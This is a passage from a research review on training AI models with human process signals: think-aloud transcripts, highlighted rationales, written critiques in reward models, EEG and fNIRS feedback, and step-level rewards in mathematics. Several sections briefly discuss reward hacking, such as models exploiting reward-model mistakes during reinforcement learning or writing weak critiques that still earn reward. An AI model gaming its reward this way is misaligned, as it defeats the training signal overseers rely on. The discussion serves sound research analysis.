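Several theories of how a person decides can usually fit the same choices, and what the person says while deciding might help distinguish them. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 72 people who talked through 19 choices between gambles. A language model repeatedly wrote small programs to predict each person's choices, either from earlier choices alone or from those choices and the transcripts.

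On ten further choices, the programs written with transcripts fitted better on average. They did better for 43 of the 72 people, which by itself could be chance, so the fit must have improved by a fairly large amount for some of them. For 50 people, the best program also belonged to a different family. The most common change was from programs that compare the two gambles directly to programs that first combine each gamble's gains, losses and probabilities into one value.

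The change of family is harder to interpret than the better fit. The search involves chance, so rerunning it without transcripts might also have produced a different family. The search also used the ten further choices to pick the best program, so those choices were not a fully independent test. Swapping transcripts between people, as in the gaze controls, would show whether the gain came from each person's own reasoning or from general hints about how people talk about gambles.

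Speech may also reveal when a judgement has gone wrong. For *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) collected 1,346 think-aloud recordings from 236 people. The 30 problems ranged from arithmetic stories to cases with no single right answer. GPT-4.1 rated 507 of the answers, or 38%, as at least as good as a reference answer. The 38% is not an accuracy rate, because another AI model wrote the reference answers for open-ended problems, and a spoken answer can be rated below a polished one without being wrong. Fifteen AI models answered the same problems, and the reported averages imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about four fifths of their answers.

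GPT-4.1 also scored each piece of reasoning from 0 to 2 on 28 features. In the human recordings, logical coherence averaged 1.81 when the answer was right and 1.02 when it was wrong. For the AI models, it averaged about 1.9 and 1.8. People's failed attempts also contained more reflection on themselves, their situation and their approach, including remarks about being bad at that type of problem. The models' failed attempts contained much less checking than their successful ones.

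A developer could use this difference to give less weight to a label when the annotator's speech becomes muddled or full of self-doubt. The evidence is indirect, though. GPT-4.1 judged both the answers and the reasoning, so part of the link may reflect biases in that one model's scoring. Asking annotators how confident they are would also be much cheaper.

### Highlighted evidence

Most training experiments have used rationales, which are easier to collect than speech. The idea goes back to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), who had annotators highlight the phrases that justified their labels for film reviews. The researchers improved a classifier's accuracy by training it to be less confident about copies of the reviews with those phrases removed than about the originals.

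Results with larger networks have been less impressive. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) tested a common method on BERT. One network learns to find the passages that people highlighted and hides the rest, and a second network answers from what is left. The table compares the method's accuracy with that of training on labels alone and that of the best of several modified versions.

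| Task | Labels only | Standard method | Best modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking answers to questions about a passage (MultiRC) | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| Checking claims against Wikipedia (FEVER) | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another (E-SNLI) | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

The standard method did worse than labels alone on two of the three tasks. The modified versions look better, but the researchers picked the best of 72 variants (36 for E-SNLI), which favours them over a baseline with fewer variants. The gain on E-SNLI could also be due to chance.

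Carton and colleagues traced the weak results partly to missing evidence. On MultiRC, showing an ordinary BERT only the highlighted sentences raised its accuracy from 68% to 74%. The advantage disappeared once about 40% of the highlighted words were missing, but adding the same amount of irrelevant text did much less harm. A network that learns to imitate highlights will miss some of them, and hiding the rest of the passage makes those misses more damaging to accuracy.

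People can also highlight too little text for a model to use. BERT gave the wrong answer for 26% of the MultiRC passages when it had only the highlighted text, though it could answer about a quarter of those correctly from the full passage. In a FEVER example, the claim was that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The annotator didn't highlight the sentence about Legendary's real owner, Wanda Group, which would have made the claim easier to reject.

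The changes that helped most on these two tasks were penalising missed highlights more heavily and marking the highlighted text without hiding the rest. Dropping the highlights that had misled BERT did not help, perhaps because it left less training data.

Highlights can reveal which label an annotator chose. In E-SNLI, annotators followed different highlighting instructions depending on the label. A model trained on highlighted text can learn to rely on the pattern of highlighting to predict the label, but that pattern is absent from new text.

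Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained four small language models on 14 versions of six tasks, using an auxiliary loss to steer attention towards highlighted words. Average scores rose in 27 of the 56 combinations, about as many as one would expect if the highlights made no difference. Only about 10 of those gains were consistent across training runs.

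The clearest exception was the task of recognising whether a sentence contains an argument. Classifiers for this task tend to learn the vocabulary of particular topics, a shortcut that fails on new topics. With highlights, BERT's score improved by 14% on unfamiliar topics but by only 1% on familiar ones, as one would expect if highlights had discouraged the shortcut. But none of the other three models improved consistently on either test, so the effect may depend on details of BERT.

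### Written reasons in reward models

A highlight shows where the evidence is, while a written critique can explain what is good or bad about it. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) adds such explanations to DPO by minimising

loss = DPO loss − γ · log P(r | x, A preferred to B)

Here x is the prompt, r is a rationale for preferring response A to response B, and γ sets the weight of the rationale. The model learns to explain the preference as well as follow it. The formula is the same whether a person or another model wrote r, so a gain from this method would not by itself show that human-written rationales help.

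Critiques fit more naturally into a *generative reward model*, which writes a comparison of two responses before choosing the better one. Developers usually train it by rewarding choices that match the human label. With only two options, it can often earn that reward with a poor critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with annotators' critiques. When the models chose the right response, their critiques failed to match the annotator's main points 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of these critiques may still have been valid, but others were clearly weak. In one example, a model preferred an answer about the French Revolution for its structure, while the annotator had objected to historical errors in the other answer.

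Wang and colleagues therefore added a bonus to the reward when the model made the right choice and its critique agreed with the human one. Another language model measured the agreement. Most preference datasets have no human critiques, so they trained a separate network to predict the bonus for pairs without them. They call this a process reward, but it differs from ordinary step supervision because it compares the model's critique with a person's own rationale.

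Across seven benchmarks, the bonus raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints the second figure as 64.8%, which doesn't match its individual scores.) The researchers also trained a chatbot with each reward model, and the effect there looked larger. AI judges preferred the chatbot whose reward model was trained with the bonus in 52% of comparisons and the other chatbot in 39%.

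A small test suggests that human critiques contain something a strong model misses. Researchers labelled 49 model-written critiques as sound or unsound. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels 73% of the time when it judged the critiques directly, and 92% of the time when it compared each critique's main points with a human critique. The 92% figure would be inflated if the researchers relied on the human critiques when labelling.

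#### Turning critiques into checklists

A single bonus uses little of what a critique contains. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, kept more of it by turning critiques into checklists. They had human critiques for 12,000 preference pairs and only labels for another 48,000. A strong language model, Qwen3.7-Max, converted the human critiques into lists of points that a good critique should make. A smaller network learned to write such lists for new pairs, and another checked the reward model's critiques against them. If a critique covers m points correctly, omits u and gets e wrong, its score is

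2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers three points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it had omitted the last point instead of getting it wrong, it would have scored 0.75. The reward model receives this score as a bonus only when it also chooses the right response. If all its attempts at a pair are wrong, it tries once more with the checklist and a list of its omissions and errors, but without the label.

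The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two base models.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Copying the 12,000 human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning from 60,000 labels | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| The same, with Wang and colleagues' bonus | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| The same, with checklists | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Copying human critiques worked less well than learning from labels, although it used only a fifth as many pairs. The simple bonus made almost no difference here. Adding checklists to labels gained about three points over labels alone, the clearest improvement from written reasons in these experiments. A chatbot trained with checklists also scored higher on three benchmarks than one trained with the label-only reward model.

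Some of that improvement may have come from Qwen3.7-Max, which is much stronger than the models being trained and probably added its own knowledge to the checklists. Training on checklists it wrote without the human critiques would show how much the critiques contributed. Accuracy rose as the researchers used more human critiques, but this also meant more checklists from Qwen3.7-Max.

The checklists also were useful only when the network that wrote them was trained further. When the researchers stopped updating that network after its initial training on human critiques, Gemma's average fell to 66.7%, slightly below the result from labels alone. The critiques seem to have provided a good starting point, which training on the labels then improved.

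### Thoughts paired with actions

An agent that learns from demonstrations could copy the demonstrator's thoughts along with their actions. Hu and Clune tested this in *Thought Cloning* (2023), using a simulated grid world of keys, doors and other objects. One part of their model learned to produce a thought, such as a plan to look for a particular key, and another part chose an action based on that thought. The model learned faster than one that copied only actions and did better on unfamiliar tasks.

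The thoughts in this experiment came from a program that could already solve the tasks, not from people. The program provided the demonstrations, and the researchers translated its internal plans into sentences. The thoughts were therefore accurate, complete and perfectly timed, which human speech is not. The experiment shows that good descriptions of a plan help an agent, but it doesn't show that recordings of people would.

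People's own reasons for their actions are scarce. *OPeRA* (2025), a dataset of online shopping sessions, has 28,904 steps but only 604 reasons from the shoppers, about one for every 48 steps. *Customer-R1* (2025) used a filtered version with 5,856 steps and 207 reasons, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the missing ones from the web page and the shopper's action. Because Claude was explaining someone else's choice after it was made, its rationales are even less reliable as a record of thought than the stocking shoppers' explanations. Like synthetic gaze, they may still help by adding general knowledge from another model. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025), models trained on real actions and synthetic reasoning predicted shoppers' actions better than models without that training.

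Almost no published work seems to train a language model on recordings of people thinking aloud. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) lists the scarcity of natural spoken reasoning as a main obstacle for models that reason in speech. Developers have mostly made their own spoken reasoning data. For *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025), researchers started with written questions and reasoning, much of it generated by an OpenAI model. They had a language model rewrite this text in a conversational style, then converted it to speech. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) describes training on about 5,000 hours of dialogue, but a language model appears to have written its "think-aloud" passages.

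Wurgaft and colleagues believe theirs is the largest think-aloud experiment yet. Its recordings averaged about two minutes and totaled around 170 hours of speech, all on one arithmetic game. That is enough to study how people reason, but very little for training a general model.

### Whether models should imitate human reasoning

Even a large collection of think-aloud transcripts might be poor data for a model to imitate. Players failed about half the problems in the Game of 24, and a model that imitated all of them would learn to overlook division as they did. A developer could keep only the successful attempts, but these would still omit the steps that people don't say aloud. A practised player may go straight from four numbers to a solution, and a model that copies the transcript learns to state a solution immediately without learning how to find one.

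Models can also learn to reason without human examples when a computer can check the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and following a format. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%. AI has since gone beyond competition problems, and *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning* cites a proof that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up". Few people could write useful demonstrations for problems this hard.

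Human reasoning is more useful when answers are hard to check. The AI models in that study checked their work much less on open-ended problems than on well-defined ones, while people checked theirs about equally often on both. As problems became less clear, people also focused more on their goals and the limits of their knowledge, while the models focused less on these.

The researchers tried to correct such habits with written instructions based on the structure of successful reasoning. For a dilemma, a model had to identify the conflicting positions, then list possible resolutions and work out the consequences of each. On open-ended problems, this raised the accuracy of the five strongest of 15 openly available models by 9.7 points. Across all problems, the strongest five gained 5.3 points and the weakest five lost 3.6. The instructions must have come largely from AI models' reasoning,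 since the human recordings covered only three of the eleven types of problem. Capable models may therefore already be able to reason this way but not do so reliably, in which case instructions could be more useful than thousands of human examples.

Imitation is essential when the aim is to predict people, as in tutoring software that has to anticipate a student's mistakes. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), Borchers, Vie and Azevedo asked GPT-4.1 to continue the speech of a novice chemistry student and compared its output with 630 remarks by ten real students. When a student had said only "Two atoms", the model continued with an orderly solution to the whole problem. Its continuations were longer than the students' and followed much more closely from what came before. Giving the model more information about the problem made this mismatch worse.

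The model also overestimated how often the students would get the next step right. It predicted 69% of the time, or 83% when it had more information, but they succeeded only about 36% of the time. Borchers and colleagues prompted the model without training it, and suggest that realistic imitation will probably require training on real think-aloud data. By contrast, the training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant consistently makes it worse at matching human behaviour, according to *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026).

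Human reasons have so far worked better as supervision when used to check a model's reasoning than when used as text for it to copy. That evidence comes from written critiques, and nobody seems to have trained a reward model on what annotators say while they compare chatbot responses. A direct test would use three groups of annotators with equal budgets. The first would think aloud while comparing responses, the second would write critiques after deciding, and the third would give only labels. Recording live speech would be worth the extra effort if it captured doubts and changes of mind that annotators leave out once they have a verdict to defend.

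## Brain and body signals as feedback

Speaking and writing take effort, and people can report only what they can put into words. The brain also reacts to mistakes automatically. When someone sees a robot reach for the wrong object, electrodes on their scalp can often detect an *error-related potential*, a small, characteristic change in voltage, within about half a second. Researchers have used this response as a reward signal for robots and game-playing programs, so the person doesn't have to press a key. Others have trained language models to predict recorded brain activity.

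### From a brain response to a reward

The electrodes record the brain's electrical activity at the scalp as an electroencephalogram (EEG). The signal is very noisy, so a trained decoder has to pick out the error response. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), five people watched a program play three simple games at one move every 1.5 seconds. For each move, the researchers cut out an 800-millisecond stretch of EEG, using the 200 milliseconds before the move as a baseline. They averaged the responses to right moves into one template and the responses to wrong moves into another. The decoder compared each new response with these templates to estimate whether the person had seen a mistake.

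A decoder has to be trained on moves that the developer already knows are right or wrong, and a developer who knows this has little need for the feedback. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by training the decoder on one game and using it on another. Given one wrong and one right move in a maze, a decoder trained on the maze scored the wrong move as more likely to be an error 89% of the time. The figure was 81% for a decoder trained on a game of catching falling eggs and 69% for one trained on an even simpler game.

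### What decoding errors do to learning

The simplest reward is a penalty of 1 point whenever the decoder detects an error. Suppose the decoder classifies 70% of right moves and 70% of wrong moves correctly. This is realistic, since Xu and colleagues' decoder was correct for 73% of wrong moves and 70% of right ones in an analysis of 12 people. A right move then loses 0.3 points on average and a wrong move loses 0.7. The right move still has the higher average reward, but the gap is 0.4 points instead of the 1 point a perfect decoder would give, so the agent needs more experience to find the right move. If the decoder's errors are independent, a majority vote over five reactions to the same move is right 84% of the time, and a vote over 15 is right 95% of the time.

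As the agent improves, more of the penalties fall on right moves:

| Wrong moves per 100 | Wrong moves penalised | Right moves penalised | Share of penalties that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 15 | 30% |
| 20 | 14 | 24 | 63% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 28.5 | 89% |

Penalties from these false alarms can outweigh the reward for completing the task. If reaching the goal earns 1 point and takes ten correct moves, false alarms subtract 3 points along the way, so the developer has to make the penalties much smaller.

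Repetition also can't correct systematic errors. Suppose a surprising but correct move triggers the decoder 60% of the time and a familiar wrong move only 50%. More data would then make the agent more likely to rate the wrong move as better. Decoding accuracy does vary with the type of mistake. Xu and colleagues' decoder was right 77% of the time when the agent moved to a wrong square and 72% when it wrongly stayed put.

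### Experiments with games and robots

Xu and colleagues reduced the effect of decoding errors by collecting the brain responses before training. Each person watched up to 20 complete games, and the researchers fitted a reward function that allowed for some wrong labels. They multiplied this reward by 3 · e^(−n/80), where n is the number of games the agent has played, and added it to the game's own reward. The weight falls from 3 to about 0.02 over the first 400 games, as the agent improves.

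With this method, the agent learned the maze about 2 to 2.25 times as fast as it did without feedback. It needed an average of 506 brain responses per person, compared with 2,070 when the person watched every training move. At 1.5 seconds per move, that is 13 minutes of watching instead of 52. But the maze was only ten squares wide, and a person could have shown the agent the route in a few seconds.

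Pressing a key is another alternative. Xu and colleagues asked online workers to mark each move in a maze as right or wrong. At the same speed of 1.5 seconds per move, the workers correctly marked 74% of right moves but only 53% of wrong ones, even after the researchers excluded a quarter of them for responding too rarely. The decoder did better on wrong moves, but the workers were unsupervised, while the people wearing electrodes were in a laboratory. Most workers also said they would need between 1.5 and 3 seconds or more per move. A fairer test would have the same people give both kinds of feedback, with enough time to press the key.

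Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, tried a harder task, in which a simulated arm with seven joints had to carry an object past obstacles. They used the decoder's estimate, p, of the probability that the person saw an error:

reward = task reward + α · (0.5 − p)

The decoder has no effect on this reward when its output is evenly split (p = 0.5), and its effect grows with its confidence. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) likewise argues that treating the signal as yes or no wastes information.

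The arm succeeded in 22% of attempts without brain signals, 37% with α = 0.3 and 14% with α = 0.5. Kim and colleagues suggest that a large α amplified the noise and made the arm too cautious. The formula might also reward taking longer than necessary, since every step that looks acceptable adds a small bonus, whether or not it brings the object closer to the goal. The differences in success are uncertain because the results varied widely (standard deviations of about 0.3 to 0.45).

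A more basic problem is that the EEG came from an existing dataset of 12 people watching other robot actions, not this arm. The paper does not explain how it matched their responses to the arm's new movements. If software selected an "error" recording whenever the arm did something wrong, the useful information came from the software, and the brain data added only realistic noise.

Newer work uses *functional near-infrared spectroscopy* (fNIRS). *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) describes the sensor as a headband that shines infrared light into the front of the brain to detect changes in blood flow. Blood flow responds much more slowly than voltage, so Santaniello, Brower and colleagues decoded it in four-second windows in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026). Their recordings came from 21 people who watched a simulated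 robot pick up and place a cube, or steered it themselves. The decoder separated good actions from bad ones with an F1 score of 0.67 to 0.72, but the score was only 0.47 to 0.50 when a middle category was included.

The researchers then gave the recorded actions to a new robot as training data and tried three ways of using the decoder's output. The robot learned fastest when they added the output to its estimates of each action's value. Using the output to decide which experiences the robot should study more often helped a little. Adding it to the reward, as the EEG studies did, made almost no difference. The signal helped only early in training, before the robot's success rate rose much above 20%.

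To check that the gain came from the brain data, Santaniello and colleagues flipped some of the decoder's answers at random, and the gain shrank as they flipped more. But flipping half the answers should leave no information about which actions were good. With half flipped, the two-category version still did about as well as the three-category one, which beat the baseline in most of the tests where people only watched. Part of the gain may therefore have come from how the method changes the value estimates. The decoder also learned from labels based on a near-optimal control program, so it estimates whether an action is good by that program's standard. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the person might judge the action differently.

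EEG and fNIRS normally require someone to wear a sensor while the agent learns. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) avoids this by training a network to predict the EEG response from images of a driving scene, then using the prediction as part of the reward. The network works like an ordinary reward model, except that it learns from brain responses instead of people's judgments. As with synthetic gaze, its output for a new scene is not a measurement of any person's reaction to that scene.

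Error-related potentials are harder to use with text. A robot's wrong move happens at a known moment, so researchers can pick out the stretch of EEG to decode. They can't time a reader's reaction to a false sentence in a chatbot's response as easily, because each reader reaches it at a different time and may need several more sentences to recognise the mistake. Eye tracking could at least show when the reader reached each passage.

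### Faces and pupils

A camera is much easier to use than electrodes. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed the faces of people watching an agent perform a task badly. A network trained on these recordings could rank events in the task by their reward. It also used live reactions to improve the agent, and it could evaluate a robot's movements in a task it had not seen before. The method depends on visible reactions, and someone who has already checked hundreds of chatbot responses may not show any.

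Pupils widen with mental effort and surprise, and many eye trackers already record pupil size. Pupils also respond strongly to light, so a change in screen brightness can hide the effect of a difficult passage. There is little evidence on whether pupil size improves a model trained on human judgements. Heart rate and breathing were uninformative in Dissanayake and colleagues' study of programmers.

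### Training models to predict brain activity

*Brain-tuning* uses brain recordings without asking anyone to judge a model's work. People listen to stories in a scanner, and researchers train a model to predict their brain activity from the same audio. The researchers hope that a model that can predict how the brain responds to language will represent language more usefully.

In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) trained speech models to predict brain activity recorded with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain. Eight people each listened to 6.4 hours of stories while the scanner took an image every two seconds. The researchers added an output layer to each of three models of about 90 million parameters and trained a separate version for each person.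 Training minimised the squared difference between predicted and recorded activity at 30,000 to 50,000 points in the brain's language and hearing areas. Finally, they tested the models on six ordinary speech tasks.

Brain-tuning improved performance on every task except recognising emotions, where results were mixed. The controls are among the most thorough in research on traces. For one of the three models, Wav2Vec2.0, they included all of the following:

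| What the model learned to predict | Result compared with the original model |
|---|---|
| Brain activity recorded during the same audio | Better on most tasks |
| Brain activity from other parts of the stories | Worse |
| Hidden parts of the audio, as in its original training | About the same |
| Internal activity of a larger speech model | Little gain on the tasks that brain-tuning helped most |
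| Internal activity of Llama 2, a text model | Better on two tasks, slightly ahead of brain-tuning on both |

The second and third rows show that the benefit requires brain activity that matches the audio. The last row weakens the case for collecting brain scans, because a publicly available text model provided slightly better training targets on the two tasks where brain-tuning helped most. The gains from brain-tuning also shrank as the speech model got larger, so it may help today's much larger models less.

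Those two tasks were identifying which speech sounds occurred in a recording and which of three types of test sentence it contained, and neither obviously requires much understanding of meaning. Moussa and colleagues still interpret the gains as better understanding of meaning. They treat the tasks as partly about meaning because training on text models also helped with them, but this is rather indirect evidence.

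In a follow-up, *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025), Moussa and Toneva trained one model on about 16 hours of recordings from each of three people. The model predicted brain activity up to 50% better than the original. For new people, it needed only about a fifth as much data to match the original model's best predictions. Its performance on the same two speech tasks improved as the researchers added data, but with all the data it only equalled a model trained on Llama 2's activity. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) found that tuning on fMRI also helps models predict recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, which suggests that they learn more than the quirks of one type of scanner. These results are useful for neuroscience, but predicting brain activity better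 does not make a model a better assistant.

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, asked whether text models need to resemble the brain. They trained BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model to keep predicting words while removing information that helped predict fMRI recordings. As a control, they did the same with the recordings in shuffled order. Across more than 200 language tests, the models trained with correctly ordered recordings did worse overall than the controls, although the results for GPT-2 were inconsistent. This would be expected if brain activity during reading reflects grammar and word meaning, because removing information that predicts the recordings would also remove information about language. The result doesn't show that brain recordings can teach a model anything it couldn't learn from text.

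Merlin and Toneva also trained models to align with the brain recordings, and these models beat the shuffled control in every setting. However, the control had learned to remove information while the brain-tuned models had learned to add it, so they differed in more than the shuffling. The brain-tuned models did better than the original models in most settings but worse in some.

### The case for brain data in AI safety

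In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) make the broadest case for learning from the brain. They argue that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that people cope well with unfamiliar situations, usually explore safely, understand what others mean and can cooperate. If these abilities depend on how the brain represents the world, fine-tuning AI on brain data might transfer some of them. They hope this would help models learn from a few examples and generalise to new situations as people do.

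People also fight wars, hold prejudices and fall for manipulation, so Mineault and colleagues propose copying only selected properties, such as robust perception. That requires knowing which parts of a brain recording reflect the desired property, and recordings don't come with such labels. The brain-tuning experiments offer little direct support for the proposal because they tested language skills, not whether a model became safer or more cooperative.

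Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, describes how brain signals could be used to train chatbots. The reward for a response would become r + αB, where r is the usual reward-model score and B is a signal from brain areas that respond to value. Alternatively, ratings could be weighted by signs of the rater's confidence in brain activity. Donoso, who works for a neurotechnology company, expects that adding EEG to annotation sessions would cost little. But as with gaze, a second model would have to predict B for the many responses that no person reads.

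Noise and small datasets are further obstacles. Brain recordings differ so much between people that researchers have to align them before pooling, and many EEG systems need calibrating for each user. In Moussa and colleagues' data, each person spent 6.4 hours in a scanner, which produced only about 11,500 images. Two of the original speech models were trained on 960 hours of audio, 150 times as long. Donoso replies that even six or eight participants were enough to improve some models, and that shared datasets and wearable sensors will make brain data more plentiful. Wider use of these sensors would also raise serious privacy questions.

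Donoso repeats a useful test from Mineault and colleagues: brain data are worth collecting if they cost less than behavioural data or contain information that behaviour can't provide. They will rarely cost less than a key press, but they clearly meet the second condition for people who can't speak or move. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) describes an interface for such users, including people with motor neurone disease. The interface estimates from EEG how satisfied a user is with a generated image and uses the estimate to guide the next attempt, without retraining the image model.

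For other annotators, the second condition would hold if their brains registered mistakes they failed to report. Researchers could test this by showing people AI outputs with known errors, asking them to report each one, and checking whether a decoder trained on their brain signals for the errors they reported also responds to the ones they missed.

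## Rewarding a model's reasoning steps or only its answers

Researchers have tested feedback on process most thoroughly in mathematics, where the process is the model's own written reasoning. Two lessons also apply to human traces. A model can learn more from feedback that locates a mistake than from a judgement of the whole solution, and it can learn to satisfy a signal about process without improving the process. The size of the gains does not carry over, because a step label, unlike a fixation, is a deliberate judgement of a line.

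Suppose a baker makes 64 rolls and burns 16 of them, and a model has to work out what fraction burned. It writes three steps:

1. 16 of the 64 rolls burned, so the fraction is 16/64.
2. Both numbers contain a 6, so crossing out the 6s leaves 1/4.
3. The answer is 1/4.

The answer is right, but the second step is nonsense. The same trick would turn 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3.

| Step | Label on the answer only | Labels on the steps |
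|---|---|---|
| 1. Write 16/64 | Rewarded | Rewarded |
| 2. Cross out the 6s | Rewarded | Penalised |
| 3. Answer 1/4 | Rewarded | Penalised or unlabelled, depending on the scheme |

Training on the answer alone makes the model more likely to cross out digits. It also penalizes good steps when a solution has nine of them and one mistake, because labeling the final answer wrong counts against all ten steps.

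### The early experiments

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on grade-school problems. The researchers trained one model by reinforcement learning, having it write many solutions and training it on those with the right final answer. They trained another to imitate solutions written by people. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model selected one. Human raters then checked solutions with the right answer for faulty steps.

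| Training | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

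The two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but the model trained on final answers made many more reasoning errors. In one solution, it stated that "there are 2 days in a day" but still correctly worked out how many face masks someone uses in two days.

Most of that difference came from copying human-written solutions. Only the last two rows isolate the effect of step labels, where the figure fell from 4.4% to 3.5%. That improvement is much smaller than the disagreement between raters. The 4.4% would be 0.6% if both raters had to find an error and 8.3% if one was enough, so people often disagree about whether a step is wrong, even in grade-school arithmetic.

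Step labels may have added so little because the reward model trained on answer labels had already learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers.

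They also had step labels for only 1,560 solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to harder, competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. Annotators knew the final answer but had no worked solution to compare with. They marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the data they stopped at the first negative step.

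The OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-4 on these labels to estimate the probability that each step was correct. They scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82, but if one of them drops to 30%, the score falls to 0.25.

A fixed model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each reward model scored them. The solution scored highest by the step reward model had the right answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. On 234 questions from newly released science and mathematics exams, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%, in the same order.

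These two reward models learned from different solutions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the labels. The answer-trained model had about ten times as much data, and the step data were mostly wrong solutions that earlier versions of the step model had scored highly. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment, with the large step model replacing the human annotators. They trained small reward models on the same solutions with three kinds of label: whether each step was correct, a single label for whether all the steps were correct, and whether the final answer was correct.

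Step labels worked best at every dataset size. A single verdict on the whole solution came second, ahead of checking only the final answer. Part of the benefit therefore comes from not rewarding lucky answers, and part from knowing where the mistake is. This is the best evidence that locating an error is useful in itself, although the labels came from a model.

How much more step labels cost than answer labels depends on whether an answer key exists. Software can check answers to MATH problems for almost nothing, so having people label the steps adds a large expense. Without a key, a person has to find a mistake to know that a solution is wrong, and marking where it occurs takes little extra effort.

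### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

Lightman and colleagues used reward models only to choose among solutions from a fixed model, not to train it. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek lists large-scale training on step rewards among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. A model in training also learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model to correct them takes considerable resources.

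DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for answers and format, but found step reward models useful for ranking finished solutions or guiding a search, which fits the OpenAI results. In ranking and search, the model is fixed, so it only produces solutions that the reward model scores too highly by chance. Reinforcement learning makes such solutions more common because it rewards them.

The OpenAI study contains examples of such solutions. In one problem, Alice and Bob have identical bags of five balls, each a different colour. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the chance that both bags end up as they began. The solution included five ways to swap balls of the same colour but left out that Bob would have two balls of that colour to choose from. Its answer was 1/6 instead of 1/3, and the step model accepted it.

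Smaller projects have also had trouble with step rewards. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying several ways of dividing reasoning into steps and scoring each step with a language model, rules, or measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these methods worked for any of three model sizes on two datasets. A scoring method that looked plausible for linear algebra was very different from one that suited logic.

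### Whether answers contain enough information

A theoretical result by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, suggests that training on outcomes need not be much worse than training on step labels. They studied learning from a fixed set of solutions, each with only a total score. Their method looks for step values that add up to the recorded totals. For example, if steps A and B together score 2, A and C score 1, and B and C score 1, then A and B must each be worth 1 and C must be worth 0, even though nobody labelled the individual steps.

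They proved that learning from total scores is no harder than learning from step scores, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. In their bound, doubling the length of the solutions can multiply the data needed by eight. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on the limits of AI systems, estimates that step labels reduce the number of examples needed for a chain of n steps by a factor of n / ln n, which is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. A reduction of that size is compatible with the theorem but would matter a great deal to anyone paying for labels.

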